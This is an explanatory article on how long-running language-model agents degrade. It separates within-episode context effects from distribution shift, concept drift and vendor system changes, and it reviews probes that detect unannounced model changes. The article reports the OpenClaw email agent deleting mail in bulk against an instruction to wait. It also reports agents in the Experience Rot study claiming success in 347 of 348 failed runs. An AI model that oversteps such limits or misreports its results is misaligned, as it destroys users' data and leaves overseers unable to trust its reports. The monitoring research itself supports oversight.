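# Within-episode degradation of AI agents, distribution shift and concept drift: how they differ and whether drift detectors can monitor long-running agents

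## What can change when an agent runs for a long time

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and running tools, such as a database query or a shell command, between the calls. Some agents finish within a minute, while others work for hours or remain in service for weeks. An agent that runs for a long time may begin to make more mistakes, and people who build and study agents often say that it has "drifted". They use the word whether the business around the agent has changed, the vendor has replaced the model, or the agent has become less reliable during a single long run while nothing outside it changed. These are different problems, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, restarting the agent will not fix an outdated purchasing rule.

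### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds. In an ordinary deployment, they stay fixed between releases, however many requests the agent handles.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLM stands for large language model). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the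 prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which may take hundreds of rounds.

A *step* is one call to the model, together with the action and tool result that follow. The *context* is everything the model receives at that step, including instructions, earlier messages, its own replies and tool results. An *episode* is one run of the agent on one task or session, from an initial context until the run ends or someone resets it. (Papers on chat systems usually count turns, one per user message, and a single turn can contain many steps.) The *harness* is the software that builds the context, runs the tools and stores any memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the harness and model together, so a change to the harness can change the agent even if the model's weights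 stay fixed.

The model itself keeps nothing from one step to the next, so whatever an agent "remembers" at step 13 about step 12 is text in its context. Anthropic's documentation, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface through which developers call Claude as stateless by default, which means that developers send the full conversation history with each request. They can also write some of the model's earlier replies themselves, and the model continues from those. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between requests, but this only changes where the text is stored.

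So the context grows. In Codex, Bolin notes, each new prompt begins with the previous one unchanged and adds the latest material at the end. Every model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. As the context nears this limit, the harness usually resorts to *compaction*, replacing older context with a shorter summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, continues from a model-written summary plus the five files it accessed most recently. The episode continues after compaction, but the context no longer matches the transcript, the complete record of the run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps the full log outside the context, so that the harness can retrieve what a summary dropped, which would otherwise be lost permanently.

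### Why an agent with fixed weights can behave differently at step 200

Some systems keep a task open over many turns, such as a procurement assistant that tracks a budget as invoices arrive (Şenol, 2026, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*). Suppose a company gives such an agent a monthly budget of €200,000 and one approval rule: post invoices up to €5,000 directly and send larger ones to a manager. Each invoice is one step, in which the model receives the invoice, requests a tool call that posts or forwards it, and states the remaining budget. About 400 invoices arrive in a month. On the first of the next month, the company resets the agent with an empty transcript and a new budget, so one month is one episode.

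At step 1, the context holds the instructions and one invoice. At step 200, it also holds the 199 earlier invoices with their replies and tool results, or a summary of these, so the same weights are processing a very different input.

Anthropic reports that models recall information from their context less accurately as it gets longer. It offers two partial explanations: the model has to relate every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, and its training texts were mostly short. The agent's own mistakes can also make its later replies wrong. If the model posted an invoice for €1,800 as €18,000 at step 40, the wrong balance stays in the context from step 41 onwards, and a reply that follows correctly from that balance is still wrong. Şenol describes this trap, in which later replies remain fluent and consistent with one another, and reports that accuracy fell from about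 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns on ledger-like tasks of matched difficulty.

The subject matter of the accumulated text also affects a model's answers, even when the text contains no mistakes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same questions with an empty context and again after other material had accumulated, without changing its weights. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 54.7%. On a separate set of political questions, the shift was 13.5% after the model had read long texts and 1.7% after it had done its own web research. The debate and reading figures are hard to compare because the questions differed, and a changed opinion is not the same as an error.

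Sometimes the change comes from the harness. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an email agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. It began deleting mail in bulk. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox. According to Yue, whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduces, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. Her diagnosis is plausible and requires no change to the model. But it was not tested in a controlled experiment, and the real inbox differed from the test one in more than size.

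An agent can also behave differently as it nears the limit of its context window, though this effect may not carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached the limit, and added context resets to the harness to prevent this. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this in the same harness, so the resets were no longer needed.

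### Two clocks

Here, e is the episode, k is the number of the step within it, and t is the calendar date. (Şenol and several others use t for the turn number, which is closer to k here.) Then c(e, k) is the context at step k of episode e, y is the model's output, and pₜ(y | c) is the probability that the system in service on date t produces output y when it receives context c. We need a probability because AI systems typically show a range of behaviours under the same input, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. One odd posting at step 200 therefore proves very little, and we have to look at error rates over many postings.

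Between compactions the context grows by a simple rule:

c(e, k + 1) = c(e, k) + y(e, k) + r(e, k)

Here r(e, k) is the text that arrives after the output (the tool result and the next invoice), and the plus sign joins texts end to end. If the vendor and the company don't change the system during the month, its weights and settings stay fixed, so pₜ is the same function at step 1 and at step 200, though its input keeps changing.

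An agent's error rate can thus depend on calendar time or on position within the episode. Calendar time passes whether or not the agent is running. Position advances only when the harness calls the model, and it goes back to 1 at a reset. Three hundred steps may take an afternoon or most of a month. If errors rise with the date, they should rise in every episode running on that date, at step 3 as much as at step 300. If they rise with position, late steps should have more errors than early ones, whatever the date.

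The clocks are hard to separate in a single log because k and t increase together. The ledger agent starts every episode on the first of the month, which makes them even harder to separate. If foreign suppliers tend to bill in the last week, late steps will look worse every month, and a manager could easily blame the length of the transcript. Starting a second agent on the fifteenth would help, because it would reach the last week's invoices with a transcript half as long.

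Changes that happen over calendar time can also occur during an episode. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) studies users who revise a request during the run, which it calls "intent drift". A base model with 35 billion parameters scored 0.745 in the clean condition and 0.296 on the conversations with revisions. The clean condition is a single turn, so the gap combines the effect of the revisions with any effect of a longer conversation. The model can also change between steps, because a stateless interface does not guarantee that the same model serves steps 199 and 200.

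A reset returns the agent to the start of an episode, but it doesn't change the date or undo what the agent has already done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) stresses that when an agent has sent money or deleted messages, clearing its history doesn't reverse those actions. If the harness stores notes and loads them into the next episode, some information from the old episode also carries over into the new context.

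### Four ways for the ledger agent to get worse

Suppose the company audits the ledger in autumn and finds a higher error rate than in spring. The company may be buying more from abroad. Say the agent mishandles 1% of domestic invoices and 10% of foreign ones, which come in other currencies and layouts. If foreign invoices rise from 5% to 40% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 1.45% to 4.6%, although the agent handles each type of invoice as accurately as before.

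Or the company may have lowered the approval limit from €5,000 to €2,000 without updating the agent's instructions. The agent still posts a €3,000 invoice directly, as it did in spring, but this is now wrong because the invoice needs approval.

The vendor may have released a new version of the model. Even a version that is better on most tasks may misread a date format that the old one handled, so the same context produces a different posting. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) observes that updates to models, prompts or retrieved documents can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to its code.

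Finally, the suppliers, the rule and the model may be the same as in spring, but the company now resets the agent only once a quarter. The agent therefore handles far more of the invoices after it has already taken a thousand or so steps. If errors become more common as the transcript grows, the audit will show a higher error rate.

| What happened | What it changes | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| More foreign invoices arrive | How often each kind of invoice appears in c | Calendar |
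| The approval limit falls | Which output y is correct | Calendar |
| The vendor updates the model | The function pₜ | Calendar, in jumps |
| The transcript grows long | The context c(e, k), as k rises | Position |

A chart of monthly errors would show a rise from the date of the change to quarterly resets. The errors still vary with position in the run, but this only becomes visible when someone sorts them by step number. More foreign invoices and a longer transcript both change the contexts that reach the model, which raises the question of whether they are fundamentally the same kind of event.

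### One word for all of them

People apply the word "drift" to every row of that table. The older usage comes from machine learning, where, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recounts it, data drift is a change in the inputs and concept drift a change in the relation between inputs and desired outputs. That covers the foreign invoices and the approval limit. For the vendor's update there is Yusuf Mirza of IBM Consulting: Mirza, in *Agentic drift*, writes that such drift occurs as "underlying models update, training data shifts or business contexts change". For the long transcript there is Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, who means a progressive degradation over extended interactions "without explicit parameter changes". So the model update that heads Mirza's list is something Rath's definition rules out. (Rath's figures come from simulated workflows, so the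 paper is better evidence of how people use the term than of how fast real agents decline.)

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) deliberately uses "drift" broadly. Xie says drift in a deployed system may occur "not only in the prompt distribution but also in the model", or in its retrieval system, tools, user feedback or refusal policy. This broad use is reasonable if the aim is to raise an alarm whenever anything shifts, but it is less helpful to the person who has to respond to the alarm.

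Work on long conversations has its own vocabulary. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) use "context drift" for a gradual divergence from behaviour that fits the user's goal, and note that others study "task drift" and "instruction drift". In their experiments the divergence levelled off, so the word "drift" does not reliably imply a continuing decline. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), "state drift" means that the current fact is in the context but the agent acts on a stale version of it. Rao and colleagues list drift among the things to monitor after deployment and describe common terminology in the area as nascent, which seems right.

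At least one phrase, "data drift", has two unrelated meanings. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that collect more data than they should. A company that saw "data drift" on a ledger agent's dashboard would not know from the label whether its suppliers had changed or the agent had started opening payroll files.

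## Distribution shift and concept drift: changes in the world

More foreign invoices and a lower approval limit are both changes in the world outside the agent. Machine-learning researchers defined these kinds of change well before language-model agents existed, mostly for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. The definitions also work for agents if one is careful about what counts as the input.

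### Two ways to split a joint distribution

Let X be an input and Y the correct output. For the ledger agent, X is an invoice and Y is the right way to handle it, such as posting it or sending it to a manager. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each pair of input and correct output. A *distribution shift* is any change in this distribution between two times, such as the month when a company tested an agent and the months when it relied on it. P describes the task and pₜ(y | c) describes what the system does with a context, so P can change while pₜ stays the same.

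The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

In the first, P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely each output is to be correct for a given input. In the second, P(Y) is how often each output is the correct one, and P(X | Y) is how often each input occurs when a given output is correct.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tie each split to a direction of causation. In some tasks the input determines the correct output, as the amount on an invoice determines whether a manager must approve it. In others the output causes the input, as a disease causes the symptoms that a doctor sees. Their main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes:

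- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable.) They use this term only where the input determines the output.
- *Label shift*, which they call prior probability shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. They use this one only where the output causes the input.
- *Concept drift*, which they call concept shift: P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. Where the output causes the input, they require instead that P(X | Y) changes and P(Y) does not.

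Label shift is easy to mistake for concept drift. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and that 90% of flu patients cough but only 20% of the others do. A coughing patient then has flu with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one in three. In winter 40% of patients have flu, and the probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. The disease and its symptoms are the same as before, but P(Y | X) has changed, and so has the best guess for a coughing patient. This problem doesn't arise when the input fully determines the label. As the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out, label shift and covariate shift can then hold at once. If the only change is that the ledger agent receives more invoices above the approval limit, it can be called either label shift or covariate shift.

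Sometimes both factors of a split change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered these cases rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases are probably not rare for deployed agents. For example, a company that starts buying abroad may get new kinds of invoice and new tax rules in the same week.

### Rival meanings of "drift"

Many authors use "concept drift" much more broadly. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) apply it to any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y). They call a change in P(Y | X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift, and count both as concept drift. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) also define a concept as P(X, Y), but they prefer the names "class drift" and "covariate drift", adding "pure" when the other factor doesn't change. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues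 (2026) still use the broad sense in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*.

For tasks where the input determines the output, the names line up like this:

| What changes | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Gama and colleagues | Webb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in P(X, Y) | Dataset shift | Concept drift | Concept drift |
| Only P(X) | Covariate shift | Virtual drift | Pure covariate drift |
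| Only P(Y \| X) | Concept shift | Real drift | Pure class drift |
| Both | No name | Real and virtual drift | Class and covariate drift |

"Virtual" is the least consistently used word in the table. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings for it. In the earliest, from 1993, the data represent the world incompletely, but the world itself has not changed. A later author used the word for changes in the data that move the boundary between categories, and another used it for changes that do not affect the target concept.

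Webb and colleagues object to the causal conditions in the 2012 scheme because, in real tasks, some inputs cause the answer and others result from it. This seems right. An invoice's amount determines whether it needs approval, but a fraudulent supplier causes an odd-looking invoice. Their other objection is weaker. They imagine two products, a and b, in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate, and then halve the rate for a. Product a's share of the defective items falls from one half to one third, so P(X | Y) has changed and this is not prior probability shift. But it fits the 2012 definition of concept shift, since the chance of a defect given the product changes while the mix of products stays constant.

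Sources also disagree about whether drift must be unforeseeable. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines it that way, and therefore does not count hotter summers and colder winters as drift. Webb and colleagues use the seasons as an example of cyclical drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) notes that new terms and new types of drift have appeared since a 2012 attempt to standardize the terminology, so that attempt evidently settled little.

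Here "concept drift" means only a change in the correct output for a given input. This narrow sense is more useful to someone who has to fix a system. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) explains that methods for real drift often reset and retrain a classifier so that it forgets the old concept. If only the inputs have changed, the old examples may still be valid, and discarding them loses useful information.

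### How quickly the change arrives

Change can happen in a day, as when a new approval limit takes effect, or more slowly, as with foreign invoices that may build up over a year. Gama and colleagues describe several patterns of drift. Drift is *sudden* when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, and *incremental* when the old sensor slowly wears out. In *gradual* drift, the old and new states alternate for a while. For example, a reader whose interest is moving from houses to holiday homes keeps going back to reading about houses. In *recurring* drift, an earlier state returns, as in fashion. A single odd data point is considered an outlier rather than drift.

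Webb and colleagues turn these descriptions into formulas, using a distance D between the distributions at two times. Drift is sudden if the passage from one stable distribution to the next takes no longer than a chosen limit. It recurs if D is zero between two separate stable periods. It is incremental if the distribution never moves back towards the old state or away from the new one. For them, "gradual" means only that no short stretch of time contains a large change, which is not what Gama and colleagues mean. The alternating pattern is what they call probabilistic drift:

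Pₜ = (1 − fₜ) · P₀ + fₜ · P₁

P₀ is the old distribution, P₁ is the new one, and fₜ rises from 0 to 1. If suppliers switch one by one to a new electronic invoice format, the ledger agent receives this kind of mixture until the last supplier has switched.

### The invoice mix and the approval rule

Take a weaker ledger agent than the earlier one, which mishandles 5% of domestic invoices and 20% of foreign ones. At first 10% of invoices are foreign, and later 40% are. The total error rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of invoice is:

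Before: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

After: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%

In a month with 400 invoices, this covariate shift raises the number of errors from 26 to 44, although the model and the rules are unchanged. Errors on domestic invoices fall from 18 to 12 because there are fewer of those invoices. The overall error rate rises by the change in the foreign share times the gap between the two error rates, which is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 percentage points. If there were no gap, the same shift would not change the overall error rate. To get back to 6.5% with the new mix, the company would have to cut the error rate on foreign invoices to 8.75%.

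The calculation assumes that the additional foreign invoices resemble the earlier ones. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "zoom-in" drift, where inputs from a familiar part of the range become more common, from "expansionary" drift, where inputs arrive from a part never seen before. If the new invoices come from a country the company has never bought from, the 20% figure may not apply to them, and someone would have to check a sample to find the right one.

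Now suppose the invoices return to their original mix, with its 6.5% error rate, but the approval limit drops from €5,000 to €2,000 and the agent isn't told. Suppose also that one invoice in ten falls between those amounts, and that the agent's errors are spread evenly over all amounts. The agent keeps posting the invoices in that band directly, so the 93.5% of them that it used to handle correctly are now wrong. The total error rate is therefore at least 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 93.5%, or 15.2%. P(X) is the same as before, but P(Y | X) has changed for a tenth of the invoices. Webb and colleagues call a change limited to part of the input range subconcept drift. They give a similar example of class drift, in which a new tax law changes which taxpayers count as compliant.

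A count of invoices by country would reveal the first change within weeks. The second change affects neither the invoices nor the agent's replies, so it shows up only when someone compares the replies with the new rule. A drift detector that monitors only the incoming invoices would miss the new limit. Cerqueira and colleagues explain that detecting a change in P(X) doesn't require labels (known correct answers), but detecting a change in P(Y | X) typically does.

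With a language-model agent, it also matters what one includes in X. If X is the invoice alone, the new limit is concept drift. If X is the invoice together with the current approval rule, the correct output for each such pair is the same as ever, and a new rule is just a new input. This is why the remedy is so cheap. Someone writes €2,000 into the instructions, whereas a conventional classifier trained on the old decisions would need new training data. (The same choice of X decides whether a growing transcript counts as covariate shift.)

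### What deployed agents run into

The text that models handle changes from year to year. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares training and test data from different years and finds that models predict text less well as the gap between the two grows. The decline is larger when the test data are newer than the training data than when they are older. A deployed agent faces the harder case, because its requests keep getting newer while its weights stay fixed.

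Websites change too. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests web agents on successive historical versions of the same kinds of site. Across versions of its shop, the average number of interactive elements on a page ranges from 4.4 to 34.7, and the text that describes a page to the agent varies fourfold in length. On its encyclopedia site, that text varies by only about a tenth. *StressWeb* (2026) alters sites deliberately and counts the runs in which an agent performs the same action twice in a row. This happened in 58.4% of runs on unaltered sites, 61.7% after changes to the page's underlying structure, and 96.0% in a condition called "Remap". The increase therefore depends heavily on the kind of change. A repeated action is also poor evidence that a site has changed, since more than half the runs on unaltered sites contained one.

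Some facts newer than the training data are new answers to old questions, which is concept drift. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test of eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. Accuracy fell sharply where the question needed the current answer, and the models often gave the outdated one. The reference answers used to score tests can also become outdated. In *WebFovea* (2026), a study of agents on live websites, the reference answers for 13 of 100 tasks no longer matched the site or relied on a different definition of the quantity, so an agent that read the page correctly would have been marked wrong.

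Other facts concern things that did not exist at training time, so the input itself is new. *HALLMARK* (2026) had models check whether citations were genuine, including citations to papers from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected more than half of the genuine citations (a false-positive rate of 0.595). The training cutoff does not fully explain such failures, since a more expensive Gemini model with a comparable cutoff did much better.

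A model's knowledge cutoff is hard to date precisely. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists July 2024 as the developer's date, September 2021 as the model's own answer and September 2023 as the measured cutoff. Whether performance appears to decline after the cutoff also depends on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight leading models showed no decline on questions that a language model had written from research papers, but a decline appeared on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. Steady performance after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle new facts.

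Tools may be the least stable part of an agent's surroundings. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the release histories of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and dropped another 22.1%. The researchers then had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's average score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Each agent began with an empty history, so outdated habits cannot explain the drop. Adding tools lowered scores the most, and removing them had little effect. The study also reports lower scores on real historical versions than on current ones, which shows that versions differ but doesn't show that newer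 ones are harder.

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed tools' descriptions, their field names and the other tools listed with them, but not what the tools do. On one set of 200 problems, these changes broke 45 calls that Qwen3.5-9B had previously got right. Here too, extra tools with similar descriptions were the main cause. All 45 failures were invalid or incomplete calls, which ordinary software can catch by checking them against the tool's current definition. A repair step built on that check recovered 33 of them.

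Changes that raise no error are harder to catch. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, many of which let every call succeed but alter the result. In one, Python's sum function became more accurate, so its results no longer matched the totals stored in a ledger. They then listed the wrong repairs possible from a set of code fragments. When tested on typical inputs, 41% of these repairs passed. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release note, cut this to 6.5%.

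### When a tool changes in the middle of an episode

All these changes begin outside the agent, and restarting the agent does not undo them. A tool that changes during a run is a less clear case, because the agent's own history then contributes to the failure. An MCP server, for example, can replace its tool definitions during a session.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, set up this situation with six models. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field to "guests". The next request in the same conversation comes with a tool definition that lists "guests", but the agent writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the call and ignores the unknown field, so it stores a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

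In other cases, the meaning of a number changed, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. The researchers compared agents that had done an earlier task on the current version of the service, agents that had done it on the other version, and agents with no earlier task. The documentation was complete in some conditions and left out what the numbers meant in others.

| Agent's history | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
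|---|---|---|
| No earlier task | 88–100% | 63% |
| Earlier task on the current version | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier task on the other version | 26–49% | 23% |

With complete documentation, agents that have done an earlier task perform perfectly if the tool has stayed the same, and agents that haven't can cope with the new version. The failures come from applying an old habit to a new format. Agents with an earlier task had largely stopped looking things up. At most 6% of them searched the documentation before first trying to change anything, whether or not their experience was out of date. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported success.

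By the definitions, this is still a change in the world, because the correct call for the same request changed on a certain date for every agent using the service, whether it was on step 2 or step 200. The renamed field is concept drift if X is the request alone, but not if X also includes the tool definition, because the agent then receives a new input, and the correct call for that input never changed. The reversed priority scale is concept drift under either choice of X, because the tool definition stayed the same while the correct call changed.

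The length of the history still matters. In a related set of tasks, success after the change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. In a log of a single run, this effect could easily be mistaken for within-episode degradation. The log would lack a comparison with runs of the same length in which the tool stayed the same, where success was 97–100%.

Although a restart does not restore the field's old name, it clears the old call from the context, which is therefore usually enough for the agent to succeed if the documentation is complete. With incomplete documentation, the success rate after a restart is 63%, compared with 100% for agents with up-to-date experience. A restart also helps less if the harness loads saved notes. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files that agents wrote in these experiments recorded the old field or value, and agents that relied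 on outdated notes succeeded 20 to 30 percentage points less often than agents with current ones.

An agent can also recover without a restart. When the documentation was complete, an instruction to check it, placed right next to the request, raised success to 99% in the same conversation. Announcing that the service had been updated only raised success from 46% to 50%. When the documentation lacked the answer, the instruction to check it barely helped, and success was 25%. Telling the agent to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch raised success to 69%, but took more than three times the usual number of model calls.

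## Changes to the deployed system: weights, serving software, harness and memory

A *system change* is a change to the agent's weights, serving software, harness or stored memory. After such a change, the ledger agent may handle the same invoice differently under the same approval rule. If a calendar service renames a field, that is not a system change, because the agent that calls it is still the same.

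*Serving software* runs the weights to answer each request. It includes the routing that picks a server for the request, the compiler that translates the model's arithmetic for a particular chip, and the code that selects each token from the probabilities the model computes. The vendor usually controls the weights and the serving software. The harness may belong to the vendor or to the company using the agent, and the agent often writes its own memory.

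### What each kind of change alters

Let w stand for the weights and s for the serving software. The model replies y to a context c with probability p(y | c; w, s), and the harness h builds that context from the transcript and the stored memory:

c = h(transcript, memory)

A change to the weights or serving software alters the model's reply to a given context, whereas a change to the harness or memory alters the context itself. Saving a context and later resending it directly to the model's API can therefore reveal changes to the weights or serving software, but not to the harness or memory, which the test bypasses.

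| What changes | Example for the ledger agent | Does the saved context now get different replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor trains the model further | Yes |
| Serving software | The vendor moves the model to another kind of chip | Yes, though often only slightly |
| Harness | A new compaction rule drops supplier names | No |
| Stored memory | The agent saves a wrong note about a supplier | No |

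The harness also controls settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. A new setting can change the reply even when the input text stays the same. This is still a harness change, because a request sent directly to the model with the old setting gets the old behaviour.

Most users can't run this comparison. They see only the replies, which vary even when the system hasn't changed, and a model name that may stay the same when it has. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, users speculated that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed its models. The cause was a set of bugs in the serving software. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between a provider swapping one model for another and behaviour changing in what the provider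 considers the same model, two situations that look alike to a customer.

### Fixed probes

A *fixed probe* is the same prompt or test, sent repeatedly in a new context each time. Because context doesn't build up between probes, a lasting change in the replies suggests that the deployed system has changed.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early comparison of model versions on ordinary test questions. The researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version had mostly stopped working through the problem step by step and called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% when half the numbers are prime. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%. OpenAI offered the versions under separate dates, so the study shows how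 much an update can change a model's behavior, but not that a model changed without notice.

Catching an unannounced change is harder because it requires frequent checks, which are expensive with a thousand questions, and these checks must allow for noise. Even with the same weights, a model's probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in the batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips.

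*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap probe that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. Some providers return that token along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them), which carry far more information than the token alone.

To compare two dates, the researchers collect N replies from each. For every token i they compute its average log probability at the first date, aᵢ, and at the second, bᵢ. (If a token is missing from one reply's list, they fill in the lowest value on that list.) The distance between the dates is the average gap over all n tokens:

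S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

For example, if two tokens average −0.5 and −2.0 at first and −0.6 and −1.7 later, S is (0.1 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.2. A permutation test then checks whether 0.2 is more than noise. It pools the 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N and recomputes S, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original S. If nothing has changed, the original S should usually be similar to those from the random splits.

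For a controlled test, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters by training them further, removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher change score than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall, repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and an earlier method that compares longer replies scored 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so log-probability tracking's advantage in AUC over the algebra questions is uncertain. But at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

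The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples). It did much worse with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. In one model, an ordinary step changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as a LoRA step.

The researchers also checked 189 live endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints. They compared each run of 24 replies with the next and, instead of using the permutation test, flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule probably missed many small changes, so the total of 37 is a poor guide to how often providers make changes the size of one training step.

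Nobody confirmed the 37 changes. Of the providers the researchers asked, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One flagged change was probably a superficial one in the tokenizer, the software that maps text to tokens, because the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. An alarm from this method is a reason to run a quality test but can't replace one.

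### Probes that need only text

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. A later method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts called border inputs, on which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks among likely tokens, to zero. On most prompts the model then gives the same token every time, even after a small change in the weights. On a border input, tiny fluctuations decide between the two tokens, so both appear across repeated requests. A small change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of them stops appearing.

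The researchers find border inputs by trial and error, sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference, and at every later check they send each prompt three more times. The method averages over the five prompts because three replies to a single evenly tied prompt all agree a quarter of the time by chance (2 × ½³). It had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning, and about 0.9 overall, at a cost of $2.20 a year.

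In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one of them Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so these figures don't show that changes have become more frequent.

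A third approach uses the same prompts for every model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, make 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and convert each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. They call the result a fingerprint. For each prompt, they measure how far the new vectors X lie from the reference vectors Y with the energy distance:

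E = 2 · mean‖X − Y‖ − mean‖X − X′‖ − mean‖Y − Y′‖

The first term is the typical distance between a new reply and a reference reply. The other two terms subtract the typical distance between replies from the same date, so E is close to zero if the two sets differ only by chance. The monitor sums E over the prompts, runs a permutation test, and accumulates the evidence over successive fingerprints.

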